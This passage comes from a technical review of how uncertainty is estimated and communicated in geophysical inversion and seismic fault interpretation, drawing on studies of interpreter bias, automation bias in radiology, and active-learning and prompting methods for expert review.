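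To correct the ranges, the researchers used four shots that they had kept out of the inversion. They drew 12 possible versions of the ground from the stated range, simulated the four shots through each, and counted how often the real recordings fell inside the spread of the simulated ones. They repeated this with wider and narrower ranges and chose the width at which this happened most often. It happens less often when the range is much too wide, because the simulated waves no longer line up with the real ones. This method widened the ranges by a factor of four. The correct factor, calculated from the true answer, which the method did not use, was 4.24.

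| Test on Marmousi-2 | Coverage before repair | Coverage after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Strong noise | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Source frequency wrong by −30% | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Only 4 shots in the inversion | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Recordings include physics that the inversion ignores | 0.38 | 0.83 |

The networks' own spread stayed at 135 to 137 metres per second in all the tests of noise, source errors and shot numbers, so it did not reveal any of these problems. In the last test in the table, the share of recordings inside the simulated range peaked at 0.71 instead of about 0.80, which a user could notice without knowing the true ground.

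The abstract reports repaired coverage of 0.89 to 0.91 across eleven conditions, but the results table gives repaired values for only eight, ranging from 0.86 to 0.97. That is still a big improvement on 0.42. A more serious limit is that the four shots came from the same survey as the others. A feature that leaves no trace in the other recordings will probably leave none in these four, so the check can't reveal how wrong the prior is about it. The method also widens every range by the same factor, which could make some too wide and others too narrow even if the average is right.

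All the tests were two-dimensional and artificial. On sections only 4 kilometres long, the waves didn't travel far enough for the check to find the best width, so it selected ranges that were too wide. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing next on a real marine survey with wells.

### Uncertainty at 81 stations in Nevada

Kim, Ravela and Evans (2026), in *The Neuro-Physical Inverter*, tested an ensemble method on real magnetotelluric surveys, which record natural variations in the Earth's electric and magnetic fields to estimate resistivity at depth. The method conditions an ensemble on each station's data, then corrects the members with a network. They report the spread at depth z as U(z), where a value of 2 means the 95% range runs from half the middle estimate to twice that estimate.

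The first test used 5,000 invented profiles. Errors are given as base-10 logarithms, so an error of 0.111 on a true value of 100 ohm-metres means a typical estimate falls between 77 and 129.

| Method | Error | Average U | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned ensemble alone | 0.131 | 1.85 | 88.6% |
| Conditioned ensemble with network | 0.111 | 2.13 | 96.8% |
| Repeated conventional inversion | 0.135 | 2.62 | 94.7% |
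| Network that gives one answer | 0.104 | n/a | n/a |

The network that gave one answer was the most accurate by a small margin, but it gave no range. Its lead disappeared when the researchers made both networks much smaller. With the correction, the ensemble's ranges were wider than necessary, which is safer than being too narrow. All these profiles came from the same prior as the training set, so the coverage figures apply to ground of that kind.

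Kim and colleagues then applied the method to 81 stations in Gabbs Valley, a geothermal area in Nevada. Nobody knows the true resistivity there, so they could not test coverage. At one station, the resistivity of the deepest layer ranged over more than five orders of magnitude in the repeated conventional inversion, but by less than a factor of two in the new method. Both fitted the data closely. The narrow range must come largely from the prior, which the researchers built from an earlier three-dimensional model of the same region. No one can check from the station's data alone whether that prior deserves so much trust.

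They confirmed how much the prior matters by running the method again with a much plainer prior. The best estimate hardly changed, but the way U(z) varied with depth changed markedly. A geologist who compared only the two best estimates would have thought that the choice of prior made little difference.

A high U(z) marks a station for further analysis but doesn't identify the problem. Kim and colleagues give three possible causes: the ground varies sideways, which their one-dimensional model can't represent; the prior is unsuitable; or the training examples don't resemble the site. Each needs a different remedy. A low U(z) doesn't show that the interpretation at a station is correct, because a prior that wrongly excludes an alternative also makes the spread small.

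### Forty runs that agree

Shaik, Singh and Mishra (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations Framework for One-Dimensional Magnetotelluric Inversion*, used a small network to represent resistivity as a smooth function of depth, and adjusted the network until the forward model reproduced the data. To measure uncertainty, they ran the method from 40 random starting points. The results varied little and lay close to the true model, and the researchers concluded that the method is stable and reproducible.

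That conclusion is sound, but the abstract also claims that different starting points give an ensemble of plausible models for estimating uncertainty. Another of their tests shows why this doesn't follow. They built two layered grounds that gave nearly the same data, one with a thin, highly conductive layer and the other with a thicker, less conductive one. The method returned a smooth profile that matched neither.

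All 40 runs use the same data, forward model and kind of network, and that kind of network tends to produce smooth profiles. If the researchers had done 40 runs on the ambiguous pair, they would probably have got 40 similar smooth curves. The low spread would have shown that the method reliably finds the kind of profile it tends to produce. To find out whether other profiles fit the data, they would have to search for them, for example by starting from each layered model or by penalising any solution that resembles the first one.

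### Ranking explanations that people wrote down

These methods draw models from one prior, so they leave open which geological explanation is right. Rashid and O'Malley (2026), in *Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion*, compared explanations directly. They gave a written description of each explanation to an image generator, which produced many maps of how easily water moves through the rock. For each explanation, they trained a network to find the map of that type that best explains the water levels measured in wells. They then used that map to simulate water flow and scored the explanation by the gap between the predicted and measured levels.

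An artificial test used a Norwegian rock formation that is a candidate for CO2 storage, with 250 measuring points. It compared a precise and accurate description, an accurate but simplified one, and a wrong one. Across 595 cases, the precise description scored better than the simplified one 58.5% of the time and better than the wrong one 82.5% of the time. The simplified description scored better than the wrong one 65.5% of the time. The average scores put the three in the right order, but a company has only one site, and on a single case the method would prefer the wrong description to the simplified one about a third of the time.

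Rashid and O'Malley also tested the method at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a store for radioactive waste in New Mexico, where new measurements had already led the operators to revise their account of a water-bearing layer. On data from 32 wells, the revised account scored 7.598 and the original 8.595, where 1 means the error equals the assumed noise of half a metre. The two accounts' predictions were typically off by 3.8 and 4.3 metres respectively. Rashid and O'Malley acknowledge that neither account fits the data to within the noise.

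The ranking matches the operators' decision, but it is weak support for the method. In the revised account, rain now affects water levels in the layer, whereas the simulation assumed a steady flow with no rain. In the test, the two accounts differed mainly by an extra instruction to draw branching channels. The researchers also scored each account on the same wells they had used to fit it, so an account that allows more varied maps may have an advantage. They have not tested how much the ranking depends on the wording of the descriptions, and they recommend scoring against wells left out of the fit.

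Even so, this is the only one of the four 2026 inversion studies that treats the explanation itself as uncertain. The experiment with 412 interpreters suggests that several people working separately could supply good candidate explanations. But if nobody proposes the right one, the method will still rank a wrong one first.

### Why uncertainty about faults stops at the fault map

Most workflows interpret faults first, then use that single fault map to estimate rock properties. Suppose a fault could be at either A or B, with a block of sandstone between them and a well on either side. If the fault is at A, the block continues the rock at the eastern well, where 22% of the volume is open space. If it is at B, the block continues the rock at the western well, where the figure is 16%. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A company that has settled on A reports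 22% plus or minus 2 points. If A and B are equally likely, the mean is 19% and the standard deviation is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 points. A set of models covering both positions would form two groups, near 16% and 22%, which even this wider error bar doesn't show.

To carry the uncertainty forward, software would draw a complete set of faults, estimate the properties given those faults, and repeat:

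p(faults, properties | data) = p(faults | data) × p(properties | faults, data).

Dou and colleagues found no workflow that draws many possible fault sets and then builds several property models for each, and they call this the most valuable open problem in their review. Fault networks usually return a separate probability at each point, so the software has no complete fault sets to draw from. Property networks mostly take a fault map as an extra input but need not rely on it fully, so changing the faults may hardly change the predicted properties. The amount of computation also multiplies, since 100 fault sets with 20 property models each require 2,000 runs over the whole volume. Researchers also rarely check the calibration of fault probabilities, so the probabilities used in the second stage could be wrong.

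Dou and colleagues write that both necessary parts, a property method that depends on the faults and a generator that samples from the posterior, are now in place. But elsewhere in the review they say that nobody has yet built a property network that must respect a full fault interpretation, so the first part seems unfinished. Until someone builds one, a company can run the property estimate once with the fault at A and once with it at B, if a reviewer has noticed that both are possible.

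## Experiments on how people read uncertainty and machine advice

Software that generates many possible models helps a company only if the people reading its output take the alternatives seriously. Several experiments have tested how geoscientists judge interpretations and how easily they get stuck on their first idea. Much of the evidence on machine advice comes from radiologists, who also have to infer hidden structures from unclear images.

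### How presentation affects confidence

In *Framing bias*, Alcalde, Bond and Randle (2017) tested whether drawing style changes how confident geoscientists are in an interpretation. They made paired versions of seismic images and interpretations from six published papers, with each pair differing in one feature, such as line thickness or colour. In a 2016 online survey, 761 students, academics and industry staff rated their confidence in the interpretations from 1 to 10.

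Alcalde and colleagues tested eight features on two images each, and 4 of the 16 comparisons were statistically significant. Removing the seismic image from behind the drawn lines, so that readers had to look back and forth between the two, had the most consistent effect, lowering average confidence from 5.8 to 5.4 on one image and from 6.2 to 5.3 on the other. Showing the seismic image in grey instead of colour lowered confidence on one of the two images, and so did drawing the lines by hand. With 16 tests, roughly one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, a strict correction, leaves only one of the four results significant. The researchers call the overall effect "subdued".

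Neither question marks on uncertain features nor dashed lines made a significant difference to the ratings. In the comments, though, 21 people praised the question marks, and eight more wanted question marks or dashed lines where the interpreter had left them out. The ratings hardly changed, so they don't support the researchers' conclusion that communicating uncertainty can increase confidence.

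For one image, the table lists an average of 6.57 for the version without question marks and 3.54 for the version with them, but the statistical test on that pair found no difference (p = 0.97). With over 100 ratings of each version, the averages and the test result can't both be right. The numbers would be consistent if the table swapped some labels between the two images. In that case, question marks changed the average by a third of a point at most, while the two underlying images differed by about three points.

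A storage company that puts a question mark on a fault through the tight layer may therefore please its readers without making them more cautious. The experiment can't settle this, because participants rated each interpretation as a whole. Someone who doubted only the marked fault might still have given the whole picture a 7. The experiment also measured participants' confidence but not whether it was justified, and 31% of them either had never interpreted seismic data or skipped the question about it.

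### The pull of a first idea

Interpreters usually work on seismic sections stretched vertically to fit a screen, which makes gentle slopes look steep. Alcalde, Bond and colleagues, in *Fault interpretation in seismic reflection data*, tested whether this affects what people see. They gave 161 students a 15-kilometre section from north-west Australia, stretched twofold or fourfold, and asked them to draw the main faults and one horizon that the faults displace.

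The stretching made little difference, but the direction in which a student drew the faults sloping mattered. The table covers the 91 students who chose one direction and also showed how the rock had moved.

| Direction of slope | Normal faults (rock stretched) | Reverse faults (rock compressed) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 35 | 1 |
| Right | 24 | 31 |

Of the 119 students who drew the faults sloping in a single direction, 67 drew them sloping right, although an existing interpretation of the section has normal faults sloping left. Almost all the students who drew them sloping left concluded that the region had been stretched, while over half of those who drew them sloping right concluded that it had been compressed.

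Alcalde and colleagues think the students settled on a direction early and fitted the rest of their interpretation to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Some drew horizons that cut across the reflections they were supposed to follow. The researchers inferred this order of events, since they didn't watch the students work. They cite similar behaviour in a 2003 experiment by Rankey and Mitchell, who gave interpreters extra well data after they had finished. Most saw no need for substantial changes, although the new data didn't fit their first interpretation.

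A network's fault map could anchor a reviewer in the same way, because it gives a direction of slope before the reviewer has looked for one. Neither seismic experiment included a network, but medical researchers have studied how people respond when a machine gives the first answer.

### Showing the machine's confidence

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) studied people who received breast cancer advice from a system that was right about 80% of the time. The paper reports that when the system's confidence score was low, participants agreed with it less and took longer over the case. When the score was high, their diagnostic performance fell slightly, and the paper suggests that they relied on the system too much. If so, they should have agreed with it more often, but the measured rise in agreement wasn't significant and could easily be chance.

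To weigh a machine's confidence against their own, readers need to know how well their own confidence tracks their accuracy. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) measured this in radiologists. With perfect calibration, each extra point of confidence would have corresponded to a 10-percentage-point increase in accuracy. Without the model's help, the increase was 5.1 percentage points, about half as much.

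Calibration also seems to affect who benefits from advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analysed 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Those who were less accurate on their own gained more from the AI, though this could partly be a statistical artefact, since people who score badly by bad luck tend to improve on a second measurement anyway. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. This fits the idea that people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice, but it is a correlation.

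Interpreters may vary in this respect too, since the novices in the *CRACKS* project were certain of a far larger share of their faults than the geophysicist was. A company could use synthetic images with known faults to test how well its reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy, which would be cheap compared with a survey.

### Wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

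The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The last column combines the two rates for a set of 40 cases with 12 wrong suggestions.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A person who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Two of the three groups did worse, and the most experienced group did barely better.

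There is a simple condition behind this. Suppose a machine is right in a share a of cases. When it is right, the reader ends up right in a share c of them, and when it is wrong, the reader corrects it in a share r. The reader does better than the machine alone only if

(1 − a) × r > a × (1 − c),

which means that the reader has to correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. For the very experienced radiologists, corrections came to 13.7% of cases and spoiled answers to 12.4%. If they had kept the same habits with a machine that was right 95% of the time, they would have corrected 2.3% and spoiled 16.8%, and their overall accuracy would have been about 80%. People would probably behave differently with a better machine, but the sum shows how a review can make good output worse.

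Fault networks often perform poorly on a new survey, so a reviewer has many errors to correct. Where a network performs well, a reviewer who redraws many faults on instinct could do harm. The condition covers only the comparison with the machine. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without one.

The experiment exaggerates some features of practice, since the machine was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately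 experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19, which suggests that experience can protect readers from being misled by false alarms. Each group's 30 readings probably came from three people, so individual habits could account for part of the pattern.

The difference between the two tasks may explain why experts resisted wrong advice in one study and not in the other. Some of the false aneurysms were normal vessel shapes that an expert could recognise and dismiss. In the other study, experts chose between neighbouring categories of suspicion, which leaves more room for judgement and makes a wrong suggestion harder to refute. If that is the reason, seismic reviewers will be good at rejecting a fault that displaces no layers and much worse at rejecting one that is plausible but wrong. They would need the most protection from advice where the data allow several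 answers.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A warning label may therefore be a weak safeguard. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

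However, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found several studies that showed little or no automation bias. They attribute much of the disagreement between studies to vaguely described tasks and too little testing with the systems' intended users. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, also warn of the opposite error, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice. A geologist who distrusts neural networks could reject a correctly identified fault for that reason alone.

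All of these experiments used medical images or tests. Geologists have more time per decision than radiologists and can often consult other data, which should help them. But radiologists eventually learn the outcome for many patients, while geologists may never find out whether a fault was there, so they have fewer chances to learn when to trust a machine.

### Before or after the reader's own answer

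*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes software used as an independent second reader, as a way to sort cases in advance, or as an assistant whose answer the reader sees before deciding. According to the paper, the assistant would probably interact most with the reader's judgement.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists first judged mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a mammogram's category, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had missed and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they could become surer of an answer without having seen anything new in the image.

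Reading first didn't stop the trainees from deferring to the machine, but it left a record of when they had deferred. All of them used the same order, so the study can't show whether reading first gives better answers than seeing the AI first. A randomised comparison of the two orders on seismic images with known faults would test whether the students' anchoring in the Australian experiment also happens with a network's map.

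Interpreting an entire survey before opening the network's output would give up most of the time the network saves. A reviewer could instead interpret a few sections that the decision depends on, such as those through the tight layer, and then compare them with the network's version. Where the two disagree, the data may allow both interpretations.

Trust also changes with use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was good, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, and we can't tell which from agreement rates alone. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all. So when a company reports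 that "an expert reviewed this map," the amount of scrutiny could vary widely.

### One possible leak path, shown four ways

Suppose an image of the storage site shows a break running up through the tight layer, blurred near the bottom and near the top. Software finds three models that fit the data. In the first, weighted 30%, one fault cuts the whole layer. In the second, weighted 35%, the fault has a gap of intact rock near the bottom. In the third, also weighted 35%, the gap is near the top. For simplicity, assume that CO2 could climb the fault only if it has no gap.

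A single map is useful for work that needs one definite geometry, such as drawing a first well path, but it can't support a judgement about risk. If the software marks a fault wherever the probability is above 50%, it marks the whole line, because the fault has a 65% chance of being present at each blurred spot. The company then sees an unbroken leak path, which has only a 30% chance of being there. If the software instead shows the most probable complete model from the same results, the company sees a gap and may conclude that the layer is safe.

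The pixel-wise confidence map shows a reviewer where to look, with 100% along most of the fault and 65% at the two blurred spots. But a reader who wants the chance of a leak path might take the lowest value, 65%, or multiply the values at the two spots and get 42%. The correct chance is 30%, because the two gaps never occur together, and the map doesn't show this.

*Communicating Uncertainty and Risk in Air Quality Maps* (2020) argues that uncertainty drawn into the main map probably influences decisions more than a separate uncertainty map beside it, which people can easily ignore.

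With three weighted alternative models, the company can see that the gaps are alternatives and work out how new data would change the probabilities. If a better survey showed that the fault does cut the bottom of the layer, that would rule out the second model and raise the chance of an unbroken fault to 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. Reviewers can also test whether each model has a workable geological history.

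*A Decision Support System for Multi-target Geosteering* (2019) describes a display of this kind for steering a well during drilling, in which users see the well's expected value and can switch between possible models within milliseconds or view them all together as a cloud of points. The designers find the cloud intuitive. For the leak path, though, a cloud would merge the models again and hide that the gaps are mutually exclusive, so switching between models is safer.

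The probability that the fault is continuous is a single number, 30%. The company can compare it with the highest risk it will accept and combine it with the chance that a continuous fault would leak, since some faults seal. It doesn't show where the uncertainty is or which measurement would reduce it.

| Form | Decision it supports | Closest evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Single map | Work that needs one geometry | Alcalde and colleagues tested single interpretations on 761 people; drawing style had little effect |
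| Pixel-wise confidence map | Where a reviewer should look | Question marks and dashed lines, which didn't change overall confidence |
| Weighted alternative models | Which data to buy, and whether a plan works in every case | Weak: design arguments from air-quality maps and geosteering |
| Probability of a continuous fault | Whether the risk is acceptable | Indirect: medical readers slowed down when a diagnosis came with a low score |

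The medical confidence scores are closer to event probabilities than to a pixel-wise map, because each score applied to a whole diagnosis. This mildly supports using event probabilities. A company will often need more than one way of showing uncertainty. It can start with the probability and look at the alternative models if the probability is too high to ignore but too low to be conclusive.

### The case for event probabilities

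Dou and colleagues, who want event probabilities instead of a spread at each point, similarly criticize accuracy scores, which barely fall when a network breaks a fault or puts layers in an impossible order. If a fault covers 10,000 pixels and a network wrongly closes a 50-pixel gap in it, the network still gets about 99.5% of the line right, but its interpretation shows a possible leak path through a sealed layer.

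Defining an event is harder than adding up the weights of the models that contain it. A 5-metre gap may be too small to see in the image and still stop the CO2, or it may contain small fractures that let the CO2 through. A useful definition would state the smallest gap that counts, for example "no unbroken interval thicker than 10 metres within the tight layer". Changing 10 metres to 3 could change the probability considerably.

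Event probabilities are harder to calibrate than pixel probabilities because one survey contains millions of pixels but perhaps only a few dozen faults that matter. Developers can collect enough cases from simulated ground, where they know which faults are continuous. On a real site, a well crosses a fault at one point, so it can reveal a gap there but can't prove that the fault is unbroken elsewhere.

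The weights can also come mostly from the prior. If the three models fit the data equally well, the 30% depends on how many faults in the training examples had gaps, or on how common the experts judged such gaps to be. The company needs to know this before it compares 30% with a limit.

### What should accompany the output

Much of the information a reader needs is about the method and is the same for every fault on the map. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scorecard for reporting such information. It rates a system from level 1 to level 4 in five categories: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. A system reaches a level only if it meets every requirement for that level. A high level for performance means that the developers know how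 well the system works, even if it works badly.

They applied the scorecard to a group of PhaseNet models, networks that mark when earthquake waves arrive at a sensor, trained on Italian data. The models got level 3 for performance because tests on Italian data gave a recall (the share of real arrivals found) of 0.80 plus or minus 0.05. They got level 1 for bias and robustness because researchers knew about some sources of bias but hadn't measured how the models would perform under changed conditions. An analyst who saw only the 0.80 would not know that recall might be different in another country.

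The worked examples that Steinmetz and colleagues give don't show whether readers of a scorecard trust a system more appropriately. The nearest evidence concerns model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's training data, known biases and intended use. Ziadeh and Knoche report that some studies found these cards reduced automation bias, while others found no effect. They also report that specialists care more about how a model works overall than about explanations of single answers, which is a reason to expect geologists to read such a card.

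For a fault map, the statement would have to cover at least the training data, the prior and the calibration. The part on training data should list the surveys or the generator used, who drew the labels, and the kinds of fault in the examples. Dou and colleagues note that developers of large pretrained models often don't disclose where their data came from, so a company may have to ask.

The statement should give the assumptions in the prior that affect the decision, such as the share of faults with gaps, and report how the answer changes under another reasonable choice. If the probability of a continuous fault is 30% when half the training faults have gaps and 60% when a fifth do, readers need both numbers.

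The calibration information should include which ground the developers tested, how many cases they had, and whether anyone has retrained the network since. Good results on synthetic ground are worth reporting, but the ground should be clearly labeled as synthetic.

For the leak path, the text beside the map might read: "Probability that the fault cuts the whole tight layer: 30%, or 60% if gaps are rarer than we assumed. The network was trained only on synthetic normal faults. Its probabilities were accurate on 400 synthetic faults, but nobody has tested them on this survey. We did not consider that the break might be the edge of a buried channel." The numbers are invented, and a real statement would need a name and a date. The last sentence of the statement may be the most valuable, because it gives a reviewer a specific alternative to test, one that no calculation would have produced.

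## Tests of ways to direct scarce expert time

Even with a statement explaining how a network works, someone must still check its output, and a survey like F3 has 400 sections. Suppose the company planning the CO2 store can pay a geologist to review 100 of them closely. The geologist could label the sections that would most improve the network, correct the network's draft with a few clicks, or take over only the cases where a review is worth its cost. Researchers have tested labelling and correcting on seismic data, but mostly with stored labels in place of an expert.

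### Choosing which sections to label

In active learning, an expert labels a few sections, and a developer trains a network on them. The network then labels all the other sections, and software scores how uncertain the labels are for each one. The expert labels the most uncertain sections, the developer retrains the network, and the process repeats until the money runs out or the accuracy stops improving.

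Averaging uncertainty over a whole section can hide the part that matters. For example, the edge of a salt body might cover 2,000 of the 179,000 pixels in an F3 section. If those pixels have an uncertainty of 0.6 and the rest have 0.05, the average is 0.056, and the section would rank below an unremarkable one with 0.06 everywhere.

*Effective Data Selection for Seismic Interpretation through Disagreement* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) proposed a remedy called ATLAS. It compares the labels from the current round's network with those from the previous round's and scores the section only on the areas where the label changed. The researchers liken the two networks to two interpreters who disagree about the same image.

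ATLAS was tested on F3 and Parihaka, a survey off New Zealand, each with labels for six rock types. Each run started with two random sections and added two per round. The table shows the mean overlap with the stored labels, averaged over all rounds.

| How software scored uncertainty | F3 | F3 with ATLAS | Parihaka | Parihaka with ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
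| Gap between the top two labels | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Probability of the top label | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

These are averages over rounds, so they measure how quickly a network improved rather than its final accuracy. Both versions reach the same accuracy once the expert has labelled the entire training volume, so the benefit is less labelling.

The tables don't include results for sections chosen at random or at even intervals, as a geologist without software might choose them. Neighbouring sections look alike, so an algorithm might not do much better than even spacing. Carpentier and colleagues chose their 11 Leeuwarden sections to represent the variation in rock types across the survey. These results don't show whether an algorithm would have chosen better.

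*Man-recon* (2022) chooses sections for the expert to label by how unfamiliar they are to the network, instead of how uncertain the network is about them. The network learns both to label seismic images and to reproduce them, and the expert labels the sections it reproduces worst. The method reached a mean overlap of 0.773 on F3, which is not comparable with the averages in the table.

Tests that use stored labels also understate the expert's work. Complicated sections take longer to label, and the software tends to select them, so halving the number of sections may not halve the hours. Interpreters also disagree most about such sections, and Benkert and colleagues treat that disagreement as a sign that a section is informative. A label teaches the network something if the network lacked examples, but if the data allow two answers, the label records which one this expert prefers.

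### Correcting a draft with clicks, sketches and wells

With prompting, the expert steers each answer without changing the network. The best-known example is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta trained on 11 million ordinary images. A user clicks on points inside and outside an object, or draws a box around it, and SAM returns an outline.

In *Domain-Guided Prompting of the Segment Anything Model for Seismic Interpretation*, a manuscript under peer review, Ahmad, Bedle and Mustafa (2026) applied SAM to seismic images without retraining it. They prompted it with boxes, then with points, then in two steps, giving SAM its own first outline as an extra prompt along with the points. Finally, they replaced the seismic image with a version computed to bring out the target. The table gives F1 scores, which for pixels equal the Dice coefficient.

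| Target | Box | Points | Points and first outline | With enhanced image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt (synthetic survey) | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Mud-filled channel (New Zealand) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Rock unit (F3) | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

A box works badly for salt because it includes so much surrounding rock. Colouring the image raised the salt score slightly, to about 0.92, but lowered the channel score from 0.78 to about 0.74, because the colours exaggerated small variations that SAM wrongly marked as boundaries.

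The researchers tested how many points are enough by generating random points from the correct answer, repeating each test 20 times. Accuracy levelled off at 8 to 12 points. The simulated expert always knew which side of a boundary a point was on, which a real expert often wouldn't in a blurred area. However, a real expert can place points more usefully. For the channel, random points scored about 0.70, compared with 0.84 for guided points and the enhanced image, though the image accounts for some of that difference.

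SAM also treats each section as a separate image, so a feature that crossed all 400 sections of a survey would take 4,000 clicks at ten per section. Ahmad and colleagues suggest carrying prompts from one section to the next.

Dou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geological Everything Model 3D*, built GEM, a network that works on the whole volume. They trained it first on more than 500 unlabeled real surveys, then on synthetic geology, where they gave it part of the correct answer and had it complete the rest. An expert can sketch a fault on one section, and GEM extends it in three dimensions.

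Researchers tested GEM on the Hikurangi margin off New Zealand, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. Existing neural networks for detecting faults missed the main faults there, and tracing them by hand can take weeks. GEM needed an average of 2.4 interactions per fault surface, although its training included only normal faults. A buried seamount and a lens of sediment took an average of 3.3 interactions each.

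On synthetic faults, GEM had no clear advantage over ordinary networks. It did much better on 20 real sections that experts had labelled. However, a sketch already contains part of the expert's interpretation, so a score against expert labels partly rewards GEM for reproducing the sketch. The interaction count also leaves out the time the expert spends deciding where the fault is.

Well logs can also serve as prompts, and they allow a more independent test because they don't depend on anybody's interpretation. On F3, the researchers gave GEM logs from three wells, and its estimates of rock properties agreed closely with the logs from a fourth. In the Delft survey, its estimates of natural gamma radiation, which helps to distinguish rock types, matched a withheld well in the upper part but drifted at depth. Each test withheld only one well, which is a small sample.

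A prompted network could also help with ambiguity. If a fault might be in either of two places, an expert could prompt GEM with each in turn and get two complete interpretations for a few minutes' work. But the developers trained GEM to produce plausible structures, so a sketch in the wrong place may still produce a convincing fault. The expert would still have to test each version against the geology.

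Not every network descended from SAM uses prompts. In their 2026 review, Dou and colleagues list Seismic Fault SAM as an example of prompting with points and boxes, but Chen, Zhang and Ma say in *Seismic Fault SAM* (2024) that they removed the prompts. They wanted a tool that non-experts could use, and they thought inaccurate prompts would make the network fail.

The expert instead labelled 900 sections of the Thebe survey for training. SAM scored 0.167 on the test sections without adaptation and 0.879 with it, just above the 0.870 of the best earlier network. Those scores use the cut-off that works best on the test set, which a company couldn't know for a new survey.

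### When a review is worth its cost

Deferral passes a case to an expert when

L_network > L_expert + c.

L_network is the expected loss from using the network's answer, which is the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the cost of being wrong. L_expert is the expected loss from using the expert's answer, calculated the same way, and c is the cost of the review. The table applies this to three imaginary sections, with reviews at £1,000 each.

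| Section | Cost of a wrong answer | Chance network is wrong | Chance expert is wrong | Network's expected loss | Expert's expected loss plus review | Review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the store, blurred | £2,000 | 30% | 10% | £600 | £1,200 | No |
| Through the tight layer, clear | £200,000 | 3% | 1% | £6,000 | £3,000 | Yes |
| Through the tight layer, two explanations fit equally well | £200,000 | 50% | 50% | £100,000 | £101,000 | No |

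A queue sorted by uncertainty would start with the section where the expert can only guess and end with the clear section, the only one worth reviewing. Reviewing the ambiguous section doesn't improve the odds of a right answer, so the company should consider a well or a new survey instead. The rule undervalues experts in one respect, because it counts only right and wrong answers, while an expert could recognise that both explanations fit and say so.

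The rule needs error estimates that companies seldom have. If a poorly calibrated network gives a 3% chance of error when the real figure is 20%, the rule will leave it cases that should go to an expert. Companies could estimate their experts' error rates on synthetic sections, but they would have to test the experts under working conditions, with the network's answer on the screen.

Dou and colleagues would send experts where uncertainty is highest, aiming for the greatest gain in reliability per unit of effort. The table shows that the greatest gain can lie elsewhere. Their discussion reports no test of a rule for choosing between the points of highest uncertainty and those of greatest gain, so the case for deferral in seismic work rests on arithmetic.

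### The errors an uncertainty queue leaves out

Suppose the geologist reviews the 40 least certain of the 400 sections, and the company accepts the other 360 without review. If the network has made 50 mistakes and 24 are in the 40 reviewed sections, the review can fix those 24. The other 26 remain in sections where the network was more confident.

Such errors are common enough to plan for. On F3, even the 30-network ensemble only moderately indicated where the labels were wrong. ATLAS has a similar weakness. Benkert and colleagues noticed that their networks consistently mislabelled rare structures in early rounds. Because those labels didn't change between rounds, ATLAS didn't select the structures until later, when the networks had learned enough for the labels to start changing.

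A random check of the accepted sections can catch this. If a share p of them contain errors, the chance that n random sections are all correct is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

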